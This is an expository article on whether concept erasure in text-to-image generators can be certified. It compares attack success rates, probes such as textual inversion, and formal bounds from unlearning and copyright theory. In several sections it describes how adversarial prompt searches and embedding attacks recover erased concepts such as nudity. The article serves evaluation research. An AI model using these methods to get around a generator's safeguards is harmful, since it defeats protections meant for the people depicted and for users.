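# Certifying that an image generator cannot produce a given concept

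## Image generators, concept erasure and the limits of testing by attack

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Developers train generators on very large collections of captioned images, many scraped from the internet. A generator can reproduce much of what those collections contain, including explicit material, the styles of particular artists and the faces of real people. Concept erasure is an edit to a trained generator, or to the procedure that draws images from it, meant to stop it from depicting one chosen concept, which may be a person, a style, an object or a broad category such as nudity. The obvious alternative is to remove the offending images and train again, which *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes as costly and often harmful to image quality.

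Researchers usually test whether a concept has been erased from an image generator by attacking it, which means searching for prompts that bring the concept back and counting how often they work. A successful attack proves that the generator can still produce the concept, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't, because a better search might have found a prompt that works. It would be better to have a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on how often the concept can still appear. What such a proof would have to cover depends on how the generator produces an image.

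### From prompt to image

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide it into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder. An image comes about in four steps:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into the prompt embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.
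2. The sampler, the code that runs the procedure, fills a small grid of numbers with Gaussian noise. This grid, the latent, is a compressed stand-in for an image, and at this point it depicts nothing.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, given the prompt embedding, and the sampler removes some of it. The two repeat this over a series of steps.
4. The decoder half of the autoencoder expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

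The network acquires its skill in training. Developers add noise to the latents of real images and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ until its estimate $\Phi_\theta(z_t, c)$ comes close to the noise they added, where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ is the prompt embedding. At generation time the sampler pushes towards the prompt harder than the network would on its own. It computes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, then exaggerates the difference by a guidance scale $\alpha$ greater than 1:

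$$\tilde{\Phi}_\theta(z_t, c) = \Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\Phi_\theta(z_t, c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

The prompt embedding enters the network through its cross-attention layers, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes. Each region of the half-finished image produces a query, and each word piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the value flows into that region. Two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compute the keys and values, which makes them a natural place to intervene. However, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out that the CLIP encoder mixes the numbers for each word with those of its neighbours. The embedding of "church" therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, so the concept has no single fixed embedding.

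Newer generators follow this outline with different parts. Lens, a 3.8-billion-parameter generator that a Microsoft team presented in *Lens* (2026), uses a 20-billion-parameter language model as its text encoder and a transformer in place of the U-Net, the older type of denoising network. It takes 20 denoising steps by default, and a faster variant takes four. A separate language model first rewrites the user's request into a detailed prompt, which the team calls standard practice in modern systems. The text a user types can therefore differ from the prompt that reaches the generator, so anyone making a claim about "every prompt" has to specify which of the two they mean.

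For a fixed prompt the embedding is fixed too, as *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. The differences between one image and the next come from the noise. Write $g(x, \xi)$ for the image that a generator makes from embedding $x$ and noise $\xi$. One prompt then gives a whole probability distribution over images, and whether the generator depicts a concept becomes a question of how often. Let $O$ be an oracle, an ideal judge that returns 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The leakage probability of an erased generator for that prompt is

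$$\Pr_{\xi}\big[\,O(g(x,\xi)) = 1\,\big]$$

Weng and colleagues tested prompts for the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. For each class, they ran five short prompt templates with 30 random seeds, the numbers that fix the noise. The object appeared in 96.1% of the images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with ESD, UCE and Receler, it still appeared in 26.5%, 18.5% and 15.0% respectively, so a tester who generated a single image from one of the erased models would most likely not have seen the object.

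### Four ways to suppress a concept

Fine-tuning continues the training of the network with a new goal. In the general form that Kim and Qi give, the developer adjusts the weights until the network's noise estimate for the unwanted concept approaches the original network's estimate for a harmless substitute:

$$\min_\theta \big\| \Phi_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \Phi_0(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) \big\|_2^2$$

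A request for "Van Gogh" then produces roughly what "artist" would have produced. ESD, from 2023, is one such method. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, with one reward for moving away from the concept and another for good images on unrelated prompts. It is designed for generators such as Flux, a transformer-based system. Erasure techniques made for Stable Diffusion had not transferred to Flux.

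Closed-form edits skip the training and solve for new attention weights directly. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) writes out the problem behind UCE, a representative example. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th concept to erase, $s_i$ that of its substitute, and $r_j$ that of the $j$-th concept to keep. For a cross-attention matrix $W$, the edit $\Delta$ is the change that makes this sum of squares as small as possible:

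$$\sum_i \big\| (W+\Delta)\,u_i - W s_i \big\|^2 \;+\; \sum_j \big\| \Delta\, r_j \big\|^2$$

The first term sends each unwanted embedding to its substitute, and the second holds the others in place. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents a current variant that repeats such updates and ends with a sparse matrix, one with many zero entries. Both terms cover only embeddings on a finite list. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) criticise the preservation term because it therefore gives no control over unlisted inputs. The same objection applies to the erasure term.

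Steering changes the sampler's path without changing the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, reviewed in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of unsafe content, so that the sampler moves away from that content. A push of constant strength can distort harmless details when the concept is absent and still be too weak to stop a determined attacker. The method in *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) therefore estimates at each step how strongly the concept seems to be present and scales the push to match.

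An output filter inspects the image and blocks it if necessary. It erases nothing from the model, though a user who sees only the images that pass may not notice the difference. Stable Diffusion has a built-in checker for sexual content, and *InGuard* (2026) describes a newer design, FlowGuard, which inspects the latent during denoising and stops an unsafe image early. Filters make mistakes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's own checker agreed with the humans on 59.0% of them, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%. Researchers use similar classifiers to score erasures, so these errors also affect published results.

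It is less clear what an edit does to the concept inside the generator. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish edits that make the concept less likely to be generated from edits that only interfere with the internal guidance that leads to it. In the second case, the generator may still be able to reach the concept by another route. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from the tested outputs does not prove its removal from the model.

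### Attack success rate

Researchers look for such remaining routes with adversarial prompts, which they obtain by an automated search for prompts that bring the concept back. The usual summary is the attack success rate. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(c)|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}(c)} D\big(f_{\theta'}(p)\big)$$

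Here $\mathcal{A}(c)$ is a finite set of adversarial prompts for concept $c$, and $f_{\theta'}$ is the erased generator. The detector $D$ is a real classifier that stands in for the oracle and returns 1 when it finds the concept. If 12 of 200 prompts bring the concept back, the attack success rate is 6%. The formula ignores the randomness of sampling by treating each prompt as if it always gave the same image. Measuring resistance to attack this way remains common practice, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) still does so.

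The rate depends heavily on which attack supplies the prompts. Miksa and colleagues compared several methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, first without an attack and then under three published ones. A selection of their results, in percent:

| Erasure method | No attack | UD attack | RAB attack | CCE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
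| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 |

Judged by the RAB attack alone, AdvUnlearn appears to remove nudity completely and ranks above STEREO. Under the CCE attack, the same edited generator fails two times in three, and STEREO does far better. MACE scores slightly better under RAB than with no attack.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. Using language models as examples, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things. One published attack study allowed 392 tries per prompt and counted a single hit as success. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing forbidden output on each independent try, the chance of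 at least one hit in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The same arithmetic applies to image generators, where each fresh draw of noise is another try.

Detector errors shift the figure further. If $\alpha$ now stands for the true success probability, TPR for the share of real successes that the detector catches and FPR for its rate of false alarms, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected rate is

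$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one of their examples, two systems each have a true success probability of 50%, and the detector is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate still averages 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the detector makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### What a larger search finds

Mansi and colleagues varied the number of queries allowed in attacks on SD-Turbo, a generator in the Stable Diffusion family that needs only a few denoising steps. They tested three versions, each with sexual content removed by a different method: ESD, UCE or TraSCE (a training-free steering method). They attacked each version with three published methods, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, at budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with five random seeds at each budget.

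At 100 queries, the attack's success rate was 0% against all three erasures, so they looked perfect. At 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE, and the highest rates for a single seed were 20%, 80% and 80%. None of the rates had levelled off at the largest budget, and the spread between seeds grew with the budget, so longer searches did not give a stable estimate either.

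Even a very small chance of leakage per query can produce a pattern like this. If each query had an independent one in ten thousand chance of bringing the concept back, a search of 100 queries would find it about 1% of the time, and a search of 10,000 about 63% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real searches do not draw their prompts independently, but it shows why finding nothing in a few queries is weak evidence that the generator cannot produce the concept.

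The experiment covers only one concept and one base generator, and Mansi and colleagues do not state how they combined the three attacks into a single curve for each erasure. I would not rely on the exact percentages.

 The direction of the result is on firmer ground, since the rate rose for three erasures that work in quite different ways.

A low attack success rate therefore depends on the search as much as on the model. For the UCE version of SD-Turbo, 0% and 65% are both correct measurements, and both depend on the attack as well as the generator. The ranking of erasure methods can also change with the number of queries. ESD and UCE tie at 100 queries, but UCE leaks eight times as often at 10,000. Figures from separate papers are even harder to reconcile. UCE let nudity through at a rate of 20% without any attack in the comparison by Miksa and colleagues, but at 0% after 100 adversarial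 queries in the experiment by Mansi and colleagues, which used a different generator and different prompts. High rates are still informative, because each success is a concrete failure that a developer can examine.

### What a certificate would add

A certificate has an upper bound $B$ on leakage, a confidence level $1-\delta$ and a stated set $S$ of inputs for which the bound holds:

$$\Pr\big(\text{leakage on } S \le B\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

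The outer probability is over the random samples an auditor uses to compute the bound. If the auditor repeated the procedure many times, the bound would be wrong in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. With $B = 2\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the auditor could claim with 99% confidence that leakage on $S$ is at most 2%. Unlike an attack success rate, that claim does not depend on how long anyone searched for a bad prompt. Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate for erased generators. Such guarantees already exist for image classifiers through randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and uses the classifier's averaged behaviour.

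Miksa and colleagues also prove a bound for their erasure method, but it limits how far the edit can disturb a layer's response to content that the generator should keep. They state that it guarantees nothing about whether the target concept is gone. The choice of $S$ also limits what a bound shows. A bound for ordinary English prompts that name the concept doesn't cover misspellings, other languages or embeddings that no prompt would produce, and a bound on the average over $S$ still allows individual prompts in $S$ to produce the concept every time.

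## What a guarantee of absence could claim

Suppose a developer wants a generator that no longer draws zebras, a convenient test case because a failure would be harmless. "No longer draws" could mean at least four things. Three concern the images and have exact formulas, while the fourth concerns the generator's weights and has no agreed formula.

### Four claims about a missing zebra

The leakage probability $p(x)$ is the chance that an image generated from prompt embedding $x$ shows the concept, here a zebra. Per-prompt absence is the claim that $p(x) \le B$ for one stated embedding, such as that of "a photo of a zebra". This is the easiest claim to test because only the noise varies. But it is very narrow, since "zebras at a waterhole" has a different embedding and may leak far more often.

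Average-case absence covers a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[p(x)\big] \le B$$

A certificate of average leakage over $\mathcal{D}$ is sensible for a company that wants to know how often its customers will receive images of zebras, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ resembles what they type. It offers little protection against someone who is trying to produce a zebra. If 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely prompts never produce a zebra and one always does, the average leakage is 0.01%. A certificate for that figure would be correct, but anyone who knew the one bad prompt could still generate a zebra every time.

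An average does limit how common such prompts are. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts that leak with probability $t$ or more is at most $B/t$. If the average is 0.01%, at most one prompt in 100 can leak at least 1% of the time. This limit is less reassuring in the continuous space of embeddings. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ spreads its weight evenly over a ten-dimensional ball, and the leaky embeddings fill a smaller ball with a tenth of the radius. The smaller ball has $10^{-10}$ of the volume and adds at most that much to the average, but an attacker may still find it through a systematic search.

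Worst-case absence is the claim that no prompt in a set $S$ leaks more than $B$, however rare it is:

$$\sup_{x \in S}\, p(x) \le B$$

A bound on the worst case over a set of inputs $S$ also holds for each input in $S$ and for every average over $S$. Choosing $S$ is difficult. If it contains only ordinary prompts with the word "zebra", it leaves out "a horse with black and white stripes". If it contains every possible embedding, it includes many that no text would produce, and the claim is then false by a wide margin for some of today's erasures.

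The leakage that Mansi and colleagues set out to certify is an average. They start from the embedding $x_c$ of a reference prompt and a matrix $U_c$ whose columns span directions relevant to the concept. The set is then

$$\mathcal{S}_r(c) = \{\,x_c + U_c\,\alpha : \|\alpha\|_2 \le r\,\}$$

and they define leakage as a probability over both the sampler's noise and a distribution of embeddings on this set. Their introduction describes the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood, which a reader could easily take for a worst-case claim. The definition doesn't support that reading.

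Removal is the claim that the generator's weights no longer encode anything it had learned about zebras. It neither implies nor follows from low leakage. A perfect output filter on an unedited generator would reduce leakage to zero without changing the weights. A generator trained from scratch without any zebra images might still draw a zebra when asked for a horse with black and white stripes, because it can combine familiar elements in ways that never occurred in training, an ability called compositional generalisation.

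### Why the bound cannot be zero

A claim that $p(x) = 0$ is hard to justify because the sampler starts from Gaussian noise. The density of this noise is positive everywhere, so every region of latent space with any volume has some chance of supplying the starting point. The denoising network is a continuous function, so if one starting latent leads to a clear zebra, slightly different latents will normally lead to almost the same picture. A small region therefore leads to zebras, and the leakage is above zero. Zero leakage requires that practically no starting latent ends in a zebra. A generator that paints every image grey would meet this condition, but no number of clean sample images can establish it for a useful generator.

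A computer draws its noise from a finite list of seeds, so in principle an auditor could check them all. A 64-bit seed has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, and checking all of them for a single prompt would take more than 500 billion years at one image per second.

Lu and colleagues sketch a related proof for samplers that add fresh noise at every denoising step. They assume that a weak trace of the concept survives in some region of latent space. The noise gives the sampler's path some chance of entering that region, and from there the concept has some chance of reappearing. They conclude that the probability of leakage is greater than zero. This follows from their assumption, but the proof can't show that a particular edit left a trace behind, and it doesn't indicate how large the probability is.

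Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that adding stronger noise at each sampling step can make an erased concept appear much more often. They tested a generator edited with ESD-u, a version of ESD that retrains the denoising network. A classifier found the erased concept in 13.0% of its images with an ordinary random sampler and in 27.7% with stronger noise. For UCE, the figure rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the stronger noise, because Lu and colleagues ran that probe several times and kept the image that best matched the concept.

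The claim therefore has to be that the probability that an image shows the concept is at most $B$, with a small positive $B$ that suits the use. If $B$ is one in a million, a service that makes ten million images from the covered prompts should expect at most ten images of zebras. Those would be harmless, but even one sexual image of a real person may be too many.

### Avoiding a concept and losing it

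Lu and colleagues name two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers the sampler away from the concept but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept itself unlikely while the guidance still works, so a request for a zebra might produce the nearest thing the generator can draw, perhaps a horse.

To tell these apart, they tested seven erasures on ten objects and three artistic styles. One probe, textual inversion, searches for an embedding that makes the erased generator produce the concept. In another, the original generator carries out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased generator finishes the image. Some of the results, as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept:

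| Erasure | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Finishing the original's image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, all seven erasure methods look successful, but their results differ under textual inversion. UCE's leakage rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, which is consistent with avoidance, while leakage for gradient ascent (training that directly lowers the likelihood of the concept) does not change. The methods that best resist textual inversion also damage unrelated concepts most. Apart from sampling and detector error, the textual inversion figures are lower bounds on the worst leakage when $S$ includes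 embeddings that an attacker can set freely. For UCE, no upper bound on leakage much below 71% could hold on such a set for all the concepts tested.

This division has exceptions. STEREO withstands textual inversion, but when given half-finished images from the original generator, it completes one in five. In some cases, extra noise made a model generate a church again after both optimised attacks had failed.

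A recovered zebra also doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because the probe may have supplied it. A latent from the original generator may already contain the animal's outline after ten steps, and an embedding fitted to pictures of zebras carries information about zebras. Shi and colleagues face the same problem with a more invasive probe, which adds directions taken from the original generator's internal activations to the activations of the erased one. After UCE had erased cats, this brought the cat back in 76% of images, against 0% with matched random directions. For Monet's style, it recovered nothing from any of the six erasures they tested. They accept that when an image is recovered, the edit may only have weakened the response, the added signal may have bypassed the edit, or the generator may have built the concept from what the probe gave it.

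A useful control would be to run the same probe on a generator that never had zebras in its training data. If the probe produced zebras there just as often, its success on the erased generator would be little evidence of what had survived the edit. Training a generator from scratch for this control takes a lot of compute, but the theory of certified unlearning is based on this comparison.

### Certified unlearning

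Certified unlearning concerns the deletion of training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$ and a procedure $M$ that removes one example $d$ from a finished model. The removal is $\epsilon$-certified if, for every example, every dataset and every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

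$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr\big[M(A(D), D, d) \in \mathcal{T}\big]}{\Pr\big[A(D \setminus d) \in \mathcal{T}\big]} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}$$

The probabilities are over the randomness in training and removal. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, no type of model may be more than about 11% likelier after removal than after retraining without the example. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring the two distributions to be identical, which retraining from scratch achieves trivially. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) also requires the model to perform well on new data after the deletion.

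Weights can be close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight. Retraining without example $i$ leaves weight $i$ at exactly zero, so any other value shows that the example was used. Their method therefore estimates the retrained weights with a single Newton step and masks the remaining error with a random term included in the original training loss. The proof covers linear models with a convex loss, so it does not apply to diffusion networks, which are nonlinear and have a non-convex loss.

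Even a perfect certificate of this type would not settle whether the generator can draw zebras. If the developer deletes one zebra photograph out of thousands, the retrained generator still draws zebras well, and the certificate only ensures that the edited generator behaves like it. Deleting every zebra photograph is more promising. A certificate for the whole batch would then make the edited generator at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely as a retrained one to leak on more than 1% of images. Somebody would still have to find out how often retrained generators draw zebras, and a few uncaptioned zebras left in the background of safari pictures could raise that rate. Mansi and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee about data removal from one about whether an adversary can still bring out the concept.

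There is some doubt about using retraining as the standard. Chourasia and Shah (2023) show in *Forget Unlearning* that retraining may fail to protect a deleted record when people choose deletions after seeing published models. For example, if one photographer withdraws a picture because of what an earlier generator produced, the remaining collection can contain information about someone else's deleted picture.

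### Near access-freeness

For copyright, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare images instead of weights. For each protected work $C$, let $\text{safe}_C$ be a generator trained without access to $C$. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator under examination produces image $y$ from prompt $x$. It is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every work $C$ and every image $y$ that it can produce,

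$$\log_2 \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

Adding up over all the images that belong to some event $E$ gives

$$q(E \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

This holds for every prompt, so it has the form of a worst-case guarantee, but the right-hand side depends on the prompt and on the choice of $C$. Let $E$ be the event that the image shows a zebra. If $C$ is a single zebra photograph, the safe generator has learned from all the others and draws zebras almost every time, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. If the developer instead treats all zebra pictures together as one protected work, the word "zebra" is nearly meaningless to the safe generator. If it draws one by accident once in a million images and $k = 10$, the bound is about 0.1%, which would be a real limit on leakage at that prompt. For "a horse with black and white stripes", the safe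 generator might draw a zebra 30% of the time, and the bound again exceeds 100%.

Vyas and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a prompt contains the full text of a protected work and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model will comply, which they consider acceptable and compare to pasting the text into a word processor. That position is reasonable for copyright, because the user supplied the work. In a test for the absence of zebras, however, an image of a zebra still counts as a failure even if the model drew it from the user's description.

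Their construction splits the training data so that no protected work appears in both halves, and trains a generator on each. For any given work, at least one of the two never had it. The combined generator gives each image the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales the result. If $d_x$ is the total variation distance between the two generators at prompt $x$ (0 if they agree completely, 1 if they never produce the same image), the combined generator satisfies the definition with

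$$k_x \le -\log_2(1 - d_x)$$

If all the zebra pictures are in one half of the training data, the generator trained on that half might produce a zebra in 96% of images while the other almost never does. Then $d_x$ is about 0.96 or more, and the factor $2^{k_x}$ that the theorem allows is about 25 or more. If the other generator's rate were one in a million, a factor of 25 would still give an excellent bound of 25 in a million. But two separately trained generators probably differ in much more than zebras, which brings $d_x$ closer to 1 and increases the factor. The method also requires two training runs and every zebra picture to be sorted correctly, so it cannot replace editing an existing generator.

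Near access-freeness does not imply removal either. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network could encode its entire training set in its weights and still meet the definition, as long as its outputs stay within the bound.

The guarantee is also weaker over many prompts than for one. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that near access-free models can enable verbatim copying. Over $n$ prompts the permitted factor grows to $2^{nk}$, so with $k = 1$ it reaches about a million after twenty prompts. Cohen constructs a model from which a fixed series of prompts extracts $k$ bits of the training data at a time. In a separate construction, a prompt that contains only the unprotected ideas of a work makes the model reproduce the work. Cohen proves only that such cases exist, and allows that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

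### Linear concept erasure

In research on language models, "concept erasure" usually means an edit to a representation, the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. *LEACE* (2023) contains a theorem that sounds close to a certificate of absence. Let $X$ be the representations of many inputs and $Z$ their labels, here "zebra" or "no zebra". $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor $b + WX$ can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. The theorem is that this happens exactly when every group has the same mean:

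$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the groups have the same mean, a linear predictor can therefore do no better than a constant predictor.

The method reaches equal means with the smallest possible mean squared change. It rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it deletes at most one direction for a concept with two groups. In a test on short biographies, the edit reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting a person's gender to chance, while their accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

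A representation can meet the equal-means condition and still fully identify the concept. Suppose the representation is a single number, equal to $+1$ for two thirds of the zebra prompts, $-2$ for the other third, and 0 for all other prompts. Both groups have mean 0, so the condition holds, yet the rule "anything other than 0" identifies every zebra prompt. Ranking prompts by the number is also informative, since a zebra prompt scores above a non-zebra prompt in two thirds of such pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns more generally that a linear score can remain informative despite equal means when the measure is ranking rather than convex loss.

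The denoising network is a highly non-linear function of the prompt embedding, so linear guardedness gives no bound on $p(x)$ in a generator. Equal means also constrain only group averages, so the embedding of an individual zebra prompt may lie anywhere. Extending the guarantee to all functions of the embedding looks hard. *LEACE* includes the conjecture that no tractable, non-destructive edit can stop a general non-linear adversary unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the concept could remain in the representation in effectively encrypted form.

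### Theorems about ideal training

A few papers announce formal guarantees for image generators directly. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, present SCORE, a fine-tuning method, as provable erasure. Let $C$ be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and let $X$ be the image. The goal is

$$P(X \mid C = 1) = P(X \mid C = 0)$$

which makes the mutual information $I(C;X)$, the amount that the image reveals about $C$, equal to zero. During training a second network, the discriminator, guesses $C$ from the image, and the developer adjusts the generator until the guesses fail.

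Zero mutual information is a different property from absence. A generator that draws a zebra for every prompt has zero mutual information, but its leakage is 100%. A generator that draws a goldfish whenever a zebra is requested, and at no other time, never leaks a zebra, but its mutual information is as high as possible.

Independence does not carry over to every adversarial choice of prompts, although Fu and colleagues argue that it does, because $P(X \mid C = 1)$ is a mixture over many prompts. Suppose half of the zebra prompts always give zebras and the other half always give grass, while neutral prompts give zebras half of the time and grass the other half. $C$ and $X$ are then independent, but, as with average-case absence, an adversary who uses only the prompts that work gets a zebra every time.

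Even with a better target, the theorem would describe an ideal optimum, and the proof does not show that the actual training reaches it. The convergence result assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step and relies on standard results about adversarial training for the rest. The actual training runs for 8,000 steps, changes only the 5% of weights with the most influence on the loss, and adds a second loss term that keeps the generator close to its old behaviour on neutral prompts.

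SCORE's bound on residual leakage was presumably meant to close that gap. If $e^*$ is the error rate of the best possible discriminator, the printed bound is

$$I(C;X) \le \log\frac{1}{1 - 2e^*}$$

This is wrong because a discriminator that never errs has $e^* = 0$, which makes the bound zero when the image reveals everything about $C$. As $e^*$ approaches 50%, where the image reveals nothing, the bound grows without limit. If $C$ is equally often 0 and 1, a correct inequality is $I(C;X) \le 1 - 2e^*$, in bits. It would still be hard to use, because a developer knows only the error rate of the discriminator they trained. A better discriminator might succeed where that one fails, just as a better attack might succeed where earlier attacks failed.

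The theorem on erasing several concepts also fails. Fu and colleagues claim that if an image carries no information about each concept separately, it carries none about them jointly. But if two words each appear in half of all prompts, independently of each other, and a generator draws a zebra when exactly one is present, the image carries no information about either word alone but still shows whether the prompt contained exactly one.

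In the experiments, a detector found the erased concept in 0.4% of SCORE's images, and 2.3% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Fu and colleagues concede that unusual paraphrases and composite prompts may bring out traces of an erased concept.

Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, offers a theorem with a more concrete condition. Let $e_w$ be the embedding of the word to erase and $e_u$ that of a neutral word such as "object". Suppose that in every cross-attention layer the edited weight matrices satisfy

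$$W_K\,(e_w - e_u) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad W_V\,(e_w - e_u) = 0$$

By the theorem, the edited generator then treats any prompt containing "zebra" exactly as the original treated the same prompt with "object" in its place. This is attractive because an auditor could check these equations on the finished weights, regardless of what happened in training.

The equations don't prove the conclusion, however. Since the text encoder mixes neighbouring words, the embeddings of "striped" and "savannah" in a prompt about zebras may also contain information about the zebra. Carter cites earlier work that found such traces in other words, but the proof compares only the keys and values of the erased word. The theorem also doesn't cover prompts that describe the animal without naming it, such as "an object with black and white stripes, grazing beside a giraffe", which might have produced a zebra in the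 original generator.

Carter's implementation of TRACE does not enforce the equations either. It computes a correction to each matrix and scales it by a factor between 0 and 1 to avoid overcorrection. With a factor of 0.8, a fifth of the gap between the key for "zebra" and the original key for "object" remains. Further fine-tuning then adjusts the same matrices with a different objective, which Carter describes as a practical way to approximate the ideal. The finished generators still produced images that a detector flagged as nudity for 2% of explicit prompts, and 5% of images still showed a style the edit should have erased.

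## Bounding leakage by sampling

An auditor can also treat the edited generator as a closed box, generate many images and count the failures. This requires no theory of how the edit works, and it leads to the simplest statistical certificate:

1. Fix a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, such as the requests for animal pictures in a service's logs.
2. Draw $n$ prompts from it independently, and generate one image from each with fresh noise.
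3. Count the images that show the concept, and call this number $k$.
4. Calculate from $k$ and $n$ an upper bound on the true leakage at a chosen confidence level.

The bound applies to the average leakage over the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[p(x)]$. Leakage on a single prompt may be far higher, and the certificate no longer holds if users' prompts stop following $\mathcal{D}$. For now, we assume that an oracle counts the sampled images that contain the concept.

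### From a count to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, covers independent results that lie between 0 and 1. If $\hat{L} = k/n$ is the observed rate, then

$$\Pr\big(L - \hat{L} \ge \epsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives a bound that holds with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$L \le \hat{L} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

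The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, makes use of the fact that each image either shows the concept or does not. It is the rate $B$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} B^i (1-B)^{n-i} = \delta$$

If no image shows the concept, only the first term remains. Then $(1-B)^n = \delta$, so

$$B = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

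At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$. The two methods give very different results for the same images:

| Images showing the concept | Confidence | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 95% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 95% | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| 0 of 12,270 | 99.6% | 0.045% | 1.5% |
| 0 of 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.0001% | 0.07% |

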